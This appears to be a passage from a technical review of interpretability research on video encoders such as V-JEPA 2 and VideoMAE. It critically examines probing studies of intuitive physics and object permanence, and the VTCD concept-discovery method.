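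Joseph and colleagues use this method to estimate that direction takes roughly 40 to 50 independent features in the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output, while the possible-versus-impossible judgment takes about 20. The results for direction also followed a sawtooth pattern from round to round, which they attribute to features that come in sine and cosine pairs.

These counts depend heavily on how the procedure is run. The figure of 40 to 50 comes from stopping once R² fell below 0.3. To compare subspaces, they continued to 0.1, which gave the 136 dimensions at layer 8. When they repeated the procedure at the same layer on 240 training clips for a steering experiment, they reached 0.1 after 25 probes, or 50 dimensions, since each direction probe removes two.

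The procedure can also count one dimension several times. A probe trained on a few hundred clips only approximates the best direction in a 1,024-dimensional space, so removing the probe's direction leaves some of the signal, which the next probe can detect. A count of 40 or more dimensions is therefore better evidence that the information is redundant than that the model needs that many to represent an angle.

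### Does the encoder contain a physics engine?

A physics engine is software that stores a few numbers for each object, such as its position and velocity, and updates them by fixed rules. Joseph and colleagues argue that the encoders instead spread physical information over many dimensions, in a form specific to each task, with no compact set of variables that the model reuses.

The chance-level overlap fits this view but is weak evidence for it. Suppose a ball moves right at one time step and left at the next, with nothing to deflect it. A system could detect the violation by comparing the two directions, then store the result along a new axis perpendicular to those that encode direction. The plausibility probe would pick up the new axis and so overlap little with the direction probe, even though the judgment depended entirely on direction. The probes were also trained on different footage,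 IntPhys scenes for one and a lone ball for the other, which could itself make their weights differ.

The argument about acceleration is similarly incomplete. Joseph and colleagues reason that a physics engine would derive acceleration from velocity, so they count it as evidence against a physics engine that both become readable at the same stage. But their clips cannot separate acceleration from average speed, and the network could compute acceleration from velocity within a single layer, which would make both readable at that layer.

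The paper's strongest evidence is that the ball's direction of motion is represented in many places. Tokens far from the ball contain it, and removing dozens of probe directions doesn't eliminate it. Changing activations along one probe direction also has little effect on the direction of motion that other probes read out. These results are hard to reconcile with an engine that keeps each object's velocity in two dimensions of that object's own tokens. But a network that computes velocity compactly and then copies it widely could still produce all of them.

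Kim and colleagues found a more compact pattern for speed. They used 1,200 Something-Something v2 clips and measured how V-JEPA 2.1's tokens changed when a clip played at half speed. Their consistency measure would be 1 if every clip changed along the same vector and about 0.001 if the directions were random. It was 0.08 for the large encoder and 0.17 for a bigger one, so most of the change was specific to each clip, but part of it was shared. A single direction estimated from only eight pairs of clips identified the speed of new clips 66 and 77 percent of the time for the two encoders.

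None of these measurements shows that the encoder, or a system built on it, uses the information. Kim and colleagues attached a language model to V-JEPA 2.1 and trained it in the usual way on captions and questions. On a speed task with three possible answers, a linear probe on the encoder scored 86.7 percent, while the language model scored 33.7 percent, about chance. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene on it. Joseph and colleagues suppressed attention between nearby tokens in the zone, which badly damaged both direction and plausibility readings.

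### Why smaller VideoMAE-v2 models lack the jump

The smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 showed no reliable jump on IntPhys. Joseph and colleagues suggest that model capacity, the amount of training data or the training objective could be responsible, but their comparison varies all three.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the jump. V-JEPA 2 Large shows it with about 304 million parameters, less than a third as many as VideoMAE-v2 Giant. Punzo and colleagues also compared three sizes of VideoMAE-v2 and found no significant differences on Minimal Video Pairs. On IntPhys 2, a harder successor to IntPhys, some differences were significant but did not consistently favor larger models. They probed only four depths, too few to show whether a sharp jump occurs.

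The smaller models do not seem to lack information about motion either. Esmati and colleagues found that a linear readout of VideoMAE-Large recovered a ball's initial velocity almost perfectly from clips of it flying along a parabola. Judging plausibility requires something more, such as detecting when an object leaves its expected path. VideoMAE-v2's pixel-filling objective may encourage this less than V-JEPA 2's does, and the giant model may compensate through its size. Testing that idea would require encoders of equal size trained on the same footage with different objectives.

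*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports a Physics Emergence Zone in the original VideoMAE-B as well, but its results show no emergence. Accuracy on IntPhys was 69.8 percent at layer 0 and peaked at 70.1 percent at layer 5. Alam defines the zone as the layers close to the best accuracy, so every network has one.

The 70 percent figure is doubtful too. When a probe scored below 50 percent on validation clips, Alam reversed its answers and reported the result, so 30 percent would become 70. Scores below chance are likely when one clip of a matched pair is in the training set and the other is in the validation set. The probe memorizes that a scene is "possible", then mislabels the impossible version of the same scene. Alam balanced the splits by label but does not mention keeping matched clips together. Scene recognition alone could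 therefore produce the reported accuracy at every layer, without any sensitivity to physics.

### Camera motion and harder physics

In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) probed V-JEPA 2 Large and Giant and VideoMAE-v2 Giant on more than 3,000 real videos from CameraBench. They trained linear classifiers on averaged tokens to answer 15 yes-or-no questions about the camera, such as whether it pans left or zooms in. They scored the classifiers by ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive clip above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

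All three encoders averaged above 90 percent, with VideoMAE-v2 highest at 93.8. Camera motion was largely readable at 20 percent of the network's depth and usually most readable at 60 to 70 percent. This confirms that motion is readable in natural video, but readability starts to rise before the Physics Emergence Zone and rises more gradually. Camera motion shifts the whole picture, so averaging over the frame hides it much less than it hides the path of a small ball.

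The same encoders stayed near chance on IntPhys 2 at every layer. Musa and colleagues attribute the difference from the original IntPhys to IntPhys 2's more complex violations and more varied scenes. The jump to 85 or 95 percent on the original may therefore be due as much to the simplicity of that benchmark as to the encoders.

Punzo and colleagues did find a signal in IntPhys 2, even with linear probes. Their score counts a scene of four clips as correct only if both possible clips rank above both impossible ones, which happens one time in six by chance. Linear probes on the largest encoders got 31 to 51 percent of scenes right. The difference in scoring probably explains part of the disagreement. Punzo and colleagues ranked clips within each scene, which cancels out differences between scenes, while Musa and colleagues ranked clips from all scenes together. The test set had only 51 scenes,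 so each scene changes the score by about two percentage points.

Direction probes can also fail when the appearance of the footage changes. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) trained direction decoders on natural videos, using either the activations of video networks or recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. It then tested them on versions of the videos with the objects' appearance removed. The decoders based on brain recordings still worked well, while those based on video networks fell to chance. Joseph and colleagues could not have detected this kind of failure because they trained and tested their probes on the same rendered ball.

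## Testing whether a model keeps track of hidden objects

Once a ball rolls behind a screen, no pixel shows it, so anything a model represents about it must come from other frames. Papers on object permanence make three different claims about this and often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the model's prediction error rises when the screen lifts and the ball has impossibly disappeared. A stronger one is that the model links the ball that comes out from behind the screen to the one that went in. The strongest is that the model's activations still contain the ball's position and identity while it is completely hidden.

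A model can pass a test of one claim and fail the others. Prediction error can rise when a frame shows an empty floor just because objects rarely vanish between frames. A tracker can match a red ball on the left to a red ball on the right by color, without representing the ball while it is hidden. Activations can also contain a hidden ball's position even if the model doesn't use it in its predictions.

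### Measuring surprise

Psychologists developed the surprise method for infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied it to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Training V-JEPA produces both an encoder and a predictor, the network that fills in the vectors of hidden patches. Most probing studies use only the encoder, but measuring surprise requires both.

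The encoder f first processes the frames up to time t. From its output, the predictor p predicts the vectors of the frames that follow. The slow-moving copy of the encoder, f̄, then computes the vectors for what actually happened. Surprise is the distance between the two:

S(t) = ‖ p(f(frames up to t)) − f̄(frames after t) ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The calculation repeats as a window slides along the clip, and the average of S(t) is the clip's score.

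A single score is hard to interpret because a busy background also raises prediction error. Researchers therefore compare two clips that are identical except for the violation, and count the pair as correct if the impossible clip scores higher. If the impossible clip scores 0.52 and its partner 0.49, the pair is correct, even if an ordinary clip of a tree in the wind scores 0.60. Random guessing would get 50 percent of pairs correct. Garrido and colleagues also judged clips without a partner, and got better results using the highest S(t) in each clip than using the average.

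The tests used three benchmarks. IntPhys and GRASP are synthetic, and InfLevel-lab uses real footage. The table gives percentages of correct pairs. The permanence columns show results for a smaller V-JEPA, trained five times, and for 20 untrained networks.

| Benchmark | Main V-JEPA, all tests | Smaller V-JEPA, object permanence | Untrained, object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 98 | 85.7 | 51.4 |
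| GRASP | 66 | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| InfLevel-lab | 62 | 72.1 | 52.5 |

VideoMAE-v2 and two models that answer in text, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The text models had a different task, since they were shown both clips and had to say which one was impossible.

Untrained networks are a useful baseline because they expose differences between clips that have nothing to do with physics. They scored 58.4 percent on GRASP's test of object support. Smaller V-JEPA models did not significantly beat them on GRASP's tests of color constancy, solidity or collisions. The scores are somewhat optimistic because Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that worked best for each model and property.

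The kind of training footage mattered more than the amount. V-JEPA stayed near chance on IntPhys when trained only on Something-Something v2, but scored over 70 percent on every property when trained on just 128 hours of tutorial videos.

*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* offers a simpler explanation for V-JEPA's high prediction error when an object teleports. Teleporting also breaks the usual low-level statistics of motion in natural video, so the error could be high even if the model doesn't represent objects. The paper describes flipped GRASP and IntPhys clips made to separate the two explanations. In an upside-down clip of a falling ball, for example, the ball moves upward against gravity but still moves smoothly.

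An experiment with filmed magic tricks gives some support to this objection. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, computed V-JEPA 2's prediction error on the films in six ways. At the moments that people had rated as surprising, the error was indistinguishable from a measure of how much was moving. However, this test is much noisier than IntPhys because a filmed trick has no matching video of a physically possible event.

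### Longer occlusions in IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido et al., 2025) is a harder benchmark in which every test involves occlusion, often for longer than in earlier benchmarks. It has 1,416 clips of about ten seconds, rendered in realistic settings, and the camera sometimes moves. Each scene consists of four clips. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, so the ball's path alone doesn't show whether a clip is possible.

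The table compares the percentage correct on the original and new benchmarks. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result, usually from about a dozen settings. They ran the held-out set once.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (Huge) | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 (Huge) | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
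| VideoMAE-v2 (Giant) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The task explains the gap between 98 percent and near chance, since the model and the scoring method are essentially the same, but it is less clear which part of the task is responsible. Visual complexity is probably not the main obstacle, because V-JEPA 2 scored 54.0 percent in the simplest scenes and 59.4 percent in the most realistic ones. The models also stayed near chance when the camera was fixed.

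Bordes and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from the models' short memory. V-JEPA models typically process three or four seconds of video at a time, so if an object disappeared before that window began, the predictor receives no frames that show it. Lowering the frame rate extends the window but makes objects jump further between frames. Rendering the same scenes with shorter and longer occlusions would show how much of the failure is due to memory.

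### Plausibility probes on the same clips

Punzo and colleagues got much better results on the same benchmark by training probes on activations. They used the same probes on five encoders and one video generator, LTX-Video. Random guessing would rank both possible clips above both impossible ones in one in six scenes. The attentive probe did so in 73.9 percent of scenes for VideoMAE, 66.0 for V-JEPA 2, 64.7 for V-JEPA, 58.8 for both VideoMAE-v2 and V-JEPA 2.1, and 48.4 for LTX-Video.

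We cannot conclude from these numbers that pixel-filling is the best pretraining method. V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. When Punzo and colleagues compared encoders of equal size, most differences between families were not significant. One exception was V-JEPA's lead over VideoMAE on Minimal Video Pairs. The smaller LTX-Video model was significantly worse than several encoders on both benchmarks.

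Much of the disagreement with Bordes and colleagues probably comes from the method of measurement. A probe trained on 604 labeled clips from IntPhys 2 can learn which activations matter, whereas a surprise score uses no labels and adds up every prediction error. This particularly disadvantages VideoMAE-v2, whose decoder predicts pixels, because errors in texture can far outweigh the error caused by a missing ball. The difference in method could also explain why Joseph and colleagues found a clear plausibility signal in VideoMAE-v2 Giant on IntPhys even though its surprise score was only 59.4 percent.

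Neither result shows what the model represents while the object is hidden. A plausibility probe receives activations from the whole clip, including frames after the reveal, so it can compare the ball seen before the occlusion with the empty space seen after it. Shuffling the frames did not change the score of either the linear or the attentive probe on V-JEPA 2.1, which suggests that the probes relied on cues that don't depend on the order of events.

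### Probing during the occlusion

To test the strongest claim, that a model keeps track of hidden objects, a researcher renders clips of an object passing behind a screen and trains a probe only on tokens from time steps in which no part of the object is visible. In VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, each time step covers two frames, so the object must be hidden in both. Its shadow and reflections must also be hidden.

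The clip should also end before the object reappears. Attention in these encoders runs both forward and backward in time, so if the ball reappears at step 7, a token at step 5 can attend to its position there. The probe would then be reading an interpolation between two visible positions.

In a predictable scene, the visible frames determine where the hidden object is. The question is therefore whether the encoder has worked out the position or the probe has. Simple baselines help to separate the two:

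- **Last visible position.** This is enough if the object stops behind the screen, and nearly enough if it moves slowly.
- **Straight-line extrapolation.** This continues the object's last visible motion at the same speed.
- **The occluder's location.** Suppose a screen is 60 pixels wide, its center can be anywhere in a range of 200 pixels, and the ball can be anywhere behind it. Guessing the middle of the screen then explains about 92 percent of the variation in the ball's position.
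- **A frame-by-frame encoder.** DINOv2 can represent the screen but not the ball behind it. If a probe on a single hidden frame does better than the occluder baseline, something in the picture is giving the position away.

A test for tracking hidden objects is badly designed if a linear probe can pass it using only the object's last visible positions. Suppose a ball is at x = 92 in one time step and x = 100 in the next, after which a screen hides it. It keeps moving at 8 pixels per step and reaches 148 six steps later. A linear probe on the tokens behind the screen predicts this position almost perfectly, even on new clips with other speeds and starting points. But the probe can calculate 148 from the last two visible positions, as 100 + 6 × (100 − 92). The encoder may have only copied those positions into later tokens, without representing the ball at 148.

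A better test makes the hidden path differ from the extrapolated one. In half the clips, a bumper stands at x = 124, visible until the screen covers it. A ball treated as a point reaches the bumper after three steps and is back at x = 100 after six, while extrapolation still gives 148. Bumper positions and ball speeds also have to vary, or the probe could learn to subtract 48 whenever there is a bumper.

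Hiding the object in a container that then moves also prevents the model from locating it by extrapolating its earlier motion, but the container's position reveals where the object is. The researcher therefore has to test whether the model represents the container as holding something, by comparing it with an identical container that was always empty. To test whether the model tracks which object is which, the researcher can similarly hide two objects in two containers and swap the containers.

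### What V-JEPA 2 keeps of a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar measured what V-JEPA 2's predictor fills in where a hidden object should be. They rendered a ball moving at constant speed over a textured background, with up to four moving rectangles as distractors. At the halfway point, the ball either continued or vanished, and the two versions differed only in the strip along its path.

In the main test, instead of using a screen, Xie and Alanwar removed the strip's tokens from the encoder's input from the halfway point on, after about half a second of visible motion. The predictor then had to fill them in from the rest of the clip. At the place where the ball should be, the researchers compared its prediction, ẑ, with the encoder's vectors for the version with the ball, z₁, and the version without it, z₀. The main score is the percentage of 60 scenes in which ẑ is closer to z₁ than to z₀.

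They used two important baselines. In one, the ball never appears, so the score shows any bias toward "present". The other copies the tokens from the last visible time step, as a model would if it simply froze the picture. Results for V-JEPA 2 Huge, by seconds since the start of the first hidden time step, were:

| Percentage of scenes read as "present" | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
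|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving ball, never shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving ball, copy of last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 8 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Stationary ball, never shown | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Stationary ball, copy of last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

The prediction thus favors the moving ball for only one time step. The Large and Giant versions lost it just as quickly. From 0.53 seconds on, the three model sizes kept a stationary ball in 13 to 41 percent of scenes on average, far less often than copying the last view would.

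These percentages exaggerate how abruptly the ball disappears, because a small shift can change which version is closer. Xie and Alanwar therefore also measured how far the prediction lies along the line between the two versions:

α = (ẑ − z₀) · (z₁ − z₀) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖²

α is 0 for the empty version and 1 for the version with the ball. For the moving ball, α was 0.43 after 0.53 seconds and 0.33 after 2.93 seconds, compared with 0.14 and 0.13 when there had never been a ball. A weak trace specific to the ball's position remains to the end. A ball that had left the frame produced almost no trace.

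The choice of probe changes the conclusion even more. When Xie and Alanwar trained a new probe on the predictor's output, it distinguished scenes with a hidden ball from the controls at least 99 percent of the time at every delay they tested. A probe trained on the encoder's vectors detects a visible ball almost perfectly, but in the predictor's output it found the moving ball in only 8 percent of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none after 1.07 seconds. The output still depends on the earlier ball, but it does not represent a ball at that place the way the encoder would. Xie and Alanwar lead with the stricter result because a system that uses the predictions would get that result.

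They also tested a ball inside a closed box. A probe on the encoder's tokens for the box classified whether the ball was inside with 91 to 100 percent accuracy for 3.5 seconds after the box closed. The box never opened in these clips, so the signal could not come from later frames showing the ball. This is the paper's best evidence that activations contain information about a hidden object, though it concerns the object's presence rather than its identity. The encoder could also attend directly to earlier frames in which the ball was visible, so it did not need to maintain a memory from step to step.

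The predictor made little use of this information. When a moving box opened after half a second, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in only 5 percent of scenes. When the box opened after two seconds, this happened in none of them. With real hands, the encoder itself lost most of the signal. A probe could detect a coin 75 to 89 percent of the time while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59 percent of the time after the hand closed.

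### Reconciling this with the IntPhys scores

In Xie and Alanwar's own run, V-JEPA 2 Huge got 84.2 percent of IntPhys pairs right, even though it loses track of a moving ball within 0.3 seconds. This may be partly because the predictor receives different input in the two tests. Surprise scoring hides everything after time t, while their main test hides only a strip of each later frame, so the predictor can fill the strip with the surrounding background without using earlier frames.

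When the ball approached for longer and 90 percent of the remaining context was hidden, as in V-JEPA 2's training, the Huge model kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds. The Large and Giant models still lost track of it almost at once, and they did much worse on IntPhys, at 61.4 and 54.2 percent. The same ability could explain both of the Huge model's results, but three models are too few to establish this.

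Other kinds of model have different weaknesses. VideoMAE-Large could reconstruct the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the base version could not reconstruct it at all. Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts a video token by token from the past. Xie and Alanwar compared the log-likelihoods it assigned to a ball and to an empty floor when a box opened. If the box had stayed still for about one or two seconds, the ball's log-likelihood relative to the empty floor was 20.7 and 18.7 nats higher, respectively, than in a control where the ball had left the scene as the box closed. If the box had moved, the differences were −2.7 and −10.3 nats.

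This result depended on the choice of control. Cosmos had only come to expect a ball somewhere in the scene, but when the moving box was compared with a box that had always been empty, Cosmos also seemed to remember the ball in the moving box, with a difference of 20.1 nats after one second. A study with only the empty-box control would have reported that Cosmos tracks objects in containers.

All these tests use simple rendered scenes with one ball speed. Xie and Alanwar did not run the two-version test on real footage of occlusions, and they did not test V-JEPA 2.1.

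### Whether training supplies the ability

Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2 Huge's predictor for 3,000 more steps on rendered scenes of balls entering boxes, which took less than an hour on one GPU. Before this training, the predictor filled in the ball when the box opened in at most 17 percent of scenes. Afterward, it did so in 100 percent, or 85 to 97 percent with photographic backgrounds. The rate at which it filled in a ball for empty boxes stayed at 0 to 2 percent. However, the training and test scenes came from the same renderer. When the last frames of a clip in the main test showed that the strip was empty, the trained predictor still filled in a ball for most of the gap. It seems to have learned a strong tendency to keep filling in hidden objects, which later evidence does little to correct.

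The same training raised the IntPhys score from 84.2 to 93.3 percent, but training that did not teach the predictor to keep a ball in a box raised it about as much. The score was 94.3 percent when the scenes still contained boxes but the predictor no longer had to fill in their insides after they opened, and 93.8 percent when nothing in the scenes moved. Even clips in which objects jumped to random places in every frame raised it to 88.7 percent, so about half of the gain may come from adapting to rendered scenes. Container training did not improve the score on IntPhys 2.

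When the model was trained further on natural video, the choice of masks affected which hidden objects it kept track of. After 16,000 more steps with V-JEPA's usual masks, the Large model kept track of a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still tended to lose a stationary one. With added masks that hide a region from some moment until the end of the clip, the model kept track of stationary balls in every scene, but after 0.8 seconds it placed a moving ball at its last visible position in 82 percent of scenes. A test with only stationary objects would have counted this as object permanence.

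In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on a much larger scale. They wrote 150 programs that render tasks, 90 on object permanence and 60 on solidity, and made 10,000 clips with each. In one task, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and reopen, so the model has to keep track of which object is in which box. The model receives the first 2.5 seconds of a clip and generates the rest.

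In blind comparisons of 14 models by 20 raters, the 16-billion-parameter model PWM-WROP ranked first among the four that continue a given video. Its rating on the Elo scale, also used in chess, was 1679.5, behind two commercial systems tied at about 1723.6. That gap means raters would prefer PWM-WROP to either system about 44 percent of the time, even though it produces video at only 320 by 192 pixels.

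The ranking shows that a model trained this way can generate convincing continuations of these tasks, but it is weaker evidence of a general ability because the 300 exam clips come from the same 150 programs as the training clips. Raters also judged only the finished video, so their ratings can't distinguish whether PWM-WROP represents an object throughout the occlusion or reconstructs it from earlier frames once the box opens. Probing the model during the occlusion, before and after training and on tasks left out of training, would help distinguish these possibilities.

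## Finding concepts by clustering features across space and time

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has already thought of and can label. Concept discovery can find properties that no one chose in advance, because an algorithm first groups similar activations from many clips. A researcher then looks at what each group covers in the videos and tries to name the group.

Ji, Wang and Kato (2022), in *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, used such concepts to explain 3D ConvNets, an older kind of video network. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, developed Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), the first such method for the attention-based models described so far.

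### Dividing a clip into segments

VTCD analyzes each attention head separately. Kowal and colleagues mainly used the heads' keys, because earlier work on image models had found that keys form the most meaningful clusters. In VideoMAE-B, each head turns a clip into an 8 × 14 × 14 grid of keys, each made up of 64 numbers.

SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) divides this grid into connected segments. It is a variant of k-means, which alternates between assigning each item to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the average of its items. In SLIC, a token's distance to a center depends on how much their keys differ and how far apart they are in the grid. A setting called compactness determines how much position counts. Because the grid includes time, a single segment can follow a hand across the frame for several time steps.

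Kowal and colleagues call these segments tubelets, though other papers use that word for input patches. Earlier methods for images divided the pixels instead, using random crops or areas of similar color. A video can be divided into far more pieces than an image, and pieces chosen by color may not match the distinctions the model makes.

VTCD then averages the keys within each segment. Kowal and colleagues used 30 clips and requested 12 SLIC segments per clip, so each head yields at most 360 vectors instead of 47,040.

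### Grouping segments into concepts

Let A be a matrix with one segment average per row. It has M rows and D columns, here 360 and 64. To find K concepts, VTCD looks for an approximation

A ≈ UV, where V = PA

- P is K × M. Each row contains non-negative weights that add up to one.
- V is K × D. Each row is the center of one concept, a weighted average of actual segments.
- U is M × K. Its non-negative entries show how strongly each segment belongs to each concept.

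With ten concepts, P is 10 × 360, V is 10 × 64 and U is 360 × 10, so UV has the same shape as A.

*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced this method as convex non-negative matrix factorization. The ordinary version requires A, U and V to be non-negative, so it can't be used on transformer activations, which include negative numbers. Multiplying and adding the non-negative entries of U and V can't reproduce a negative entry in A. The convex version requires only P and U to be non-negative, so the centers can contain negative numbers.

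Keys come straight from a linear map with weights of both signs, so they would contain negative values even without GELU, the function Kowal and colleagues credit for them. GELU is used inside transformers and lets some negative numbers through, unlike the ReLU in many older networks.

The matrix shapes printed in the VTCD paper do not fit this method. The printed weight matrix has one row for each of the D numbers in a vector, so it would mix those numbers instead of averaging segments. A reimplementation of VTCD is better based on the original definition by Ding and colleagues, which stores each data point as a column, the transpose of the layout above.

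Requiring the centers to be averages of real data makes the fit slightly worse. On a small example with seven data points and two clusters, Ding and colleagues report an error of 0.309, compared with 0.279 for singular value decomposition, which gives the best possible fit with two components. But the centers almost matched those from k-means, which makes them easier to interpret.

### Scoring importance when concepts are redundant

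Each concept covers certain tokens in each clip. A researcher can test whether the model depends on a concept by setting the head's values at those tokens to zero and measuring how much performance falls. Performance usually falls very little in a transformer, because other heads carry similar information.

VTCD therefore masks many randomly chosen concepts at once, across all heads and layers, and repeats this thousands of times. A concept's importance is the average drop in performance over the random sets that contain it. The published formula instead divides by the total number of sets, which gives the same ranking if every concept is masked equally often.

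Suppose concepts A and B both show which way someone pushes a cup, and the model needs only one of them. Concept C provides a minor clue about the cup. Masking each possible combination has these effects:

| Concepts masked | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 60 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A, B and C | 70 |

Masking one concept at a time makes C look like the only important one. If all eight combinations are equally likely, A's importance is (0 + 60 + 10 + 70) / 4 = 35, and B's is the same. C's is (10 + 10 + 10 + 70) / 4 = 25, so A and B now rank above it.

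The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. A fourth concept with no effect would still score 20, the average drop over all eight combinations, because other concepts are masked along with it. Subtracting from each concept's score the average drop when that concept is not masked gives 30 for A and B, 10 for C and 0 for the fourth concept.

Neither version shows that A and B duplicate each other, so a researcher can't add up their scores to predict the effect of removing both. *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) found that masking the quarter of V-JEPA's heads with the shortest spatial attention range did more damage than masking the quarter with the highest individual scores.

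### Tests on TCOW and VideoMAE

Kowal and colleagues tested VTCD mainly on two models. The first, TCOW, receives a video and the outline of one object in the first frame, then marks that object in every frame, even when something hides it. It was trained on synthetic Kubric videos with labels for hidden objects. The second was a VideoMAE trained to classify actions in Something-Something v2.

To test the importance ranking, the researchers removed concepts one after another and tracked the model's performance. If the ranking is right, performance should fall quickly when the most important concepts are removed first and slowly when they are removed last. The table summarizes each performance curve with one number. The comparison method cuts the video into random crops, and the middle row combines those crops with VTCD's importance score.

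| Segments and importance score | TCOW, most important first (lower is better) | TCOW, least important first (higher is better) | VideoMAE, most important first (lower is better) | VideoMAE, least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, one concept masked at a time | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops, random sets masked | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
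| VTCD segments, random sets masked | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

VTCD's importance score made the biggest difference for VideoMAE, where it doubled the result for removing the least important concepts first. It changed little for TCOW, where most of the improvement came from the segments. A gradient-based score did about as well as VTCD's on TCOW but much worse on VideoMAE, so masking random sets of concepts is more necessary for some models than for others.

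Removing up to 70 percent of the least important concepts even raised VideoMAE's accuracy. Kowal and colleagues think the removed concepts carried information irrelevant to the target class. But they ranked concepts for one class at a time, and accuracy on that class's clips would also rise if the model chose the class more often for all clips. Counting how often the model wrongly assigns the class to clips of other classes would distinguish these explanations.

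The same question applies to their experiment with removing whole heads. They ranked VideoMAE's heads on six classes that involve spilling. Removing the lowest-ranked third raised accuracy on those classes from 37.1 to 41.4 percent, while removing half left it at 37.8 percent. Because the six classes are a small fraction of the model's total, the result supports removing heads to specialize a model but not to improve it in general.

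They also report that removing a third of the heads cut computation by 33 percent, from 180.5 to 121.5 billion operations per clip. This seems too large a reduction for removing heads alone. In a model of this size, attention accounts for about half of the computation and the small networks that process each token account for most of the rest, so removing a third of the heads should cut the total by about 17 percent. The reported figures match an estimate in which the computation in entire layers shrinks in proportion to the number of heads.

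### Comparing concepts with labeled objects

The paper's appendix contains the most direct check of what the concepts cover. TCOW was trained to mark target objects, the things that hide them and the containers that hold them, so some of its concepts should match these. Kowal and colleagues compared the best-matching concept with the correct outline using intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together.

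| Overlap with the correct outline (%) | Target object | Occluders | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 3.0 | 31.5 | 43.3 |
| VTCD | 19.2 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| TCOW's own output | 36.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 |

The paper's claim that VTCD reaches up to 94 percent of TCOW's performance holds only for containers. For the target object, the figure is 52 percent. Choosing the best match from many concepts also tends to raise scores, though the random crops had the same advantage.

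The result for the target is the most relevant to object permanence. The VTCD project page describes one concept in layer 10 of TCOW as a container with an object inside, and one in layer 12 as tracking through occlusions. But without a control using empty containers, a segment around a container could reflect only the container's visible appearance.

### Concepts that several models share

Kowal and colleagues then looked for concepts that appear in several models, which they call Rosetta concepts. They added InternVideo, which was trained to match videos with text, and a VideoMAE trained only to fill in hidden patches. Two concepts match if they cover the same parts of the same videos. They scored a group of four concepts by dividing the number of tokens that all four cover by the number that at least one covers.

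Forty groups of concepts spanned all four models in a comparison that used clips from two action classes and only the most important 15 percent of each model's concepts. These groups had an average overlap of 17.1 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for all possible groups of four.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kowal and colleagues kept only groups with an overlap above 15 percent, so the average had to be higher than that. Two of the models are also versions of VideoMAE, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. Repeating the search with untrained networks would show how much overlap arises just from cutting the same grid into a few connected pieces.

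The matches still suggest that the models share a progression across layers. Early layers contain concepts that cover a fixed region of the frame, and middle layers contain concepts that follow individual objects. All the models except TCOW, which was trained on synthetic scenes, also have concepts for hands. In deeper layers, three of the four models have a concept that covers a container before an object drops into it. The exception is InternVideo, which Kowal and colleagues note was trained mostly on still images.

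VideoMAE's two most important concepts for "Dropping something into something" are highly specific. The first covers the object until it drops, then both the object and the container. The second covers a ring-shaped region that includes the container but not the object. The third most important concept only marks the center of the frame.

Object concepts also carry over to new footage. On DAVIS'16, a benchmark for outlining a moving object, concepts from the VideoMAE trained without labels overlapped with the correct outlines by 45.0 percent. Refining the outlines with SAM, a separate segmentation model, raised the overlap to 68.1 percent.

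### What clustering can miss or invent

A concept can follow an object through a clip without being a temporal feature. If a head responds to red balls in each frame separately, SLIC can connect those responses into a segment that follows one ball. SLIC would probably do the same with features from DINOv2, which encodes each frame on its own. Averaging over the segment then discards the order of its time steps. VTCD's tracking concepts therefore show that a model represents an object similarly from frame to frame, which it can do without representing motion.

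Some concepts may also come from SLIC's preference for compact segments. Where neighboring tokens have similar keys, SLIC sets the boundaries by position, and the resulting blocks can be mistaken for evidence that the model encodes location. Kowal and colleagues tuned compactness for each model, using values from 0.01 to 0.15. Mirroring the clips is a simple check, because a concept for the left side of the frame should stay on the left, while a concept for a cup should move with the cup.

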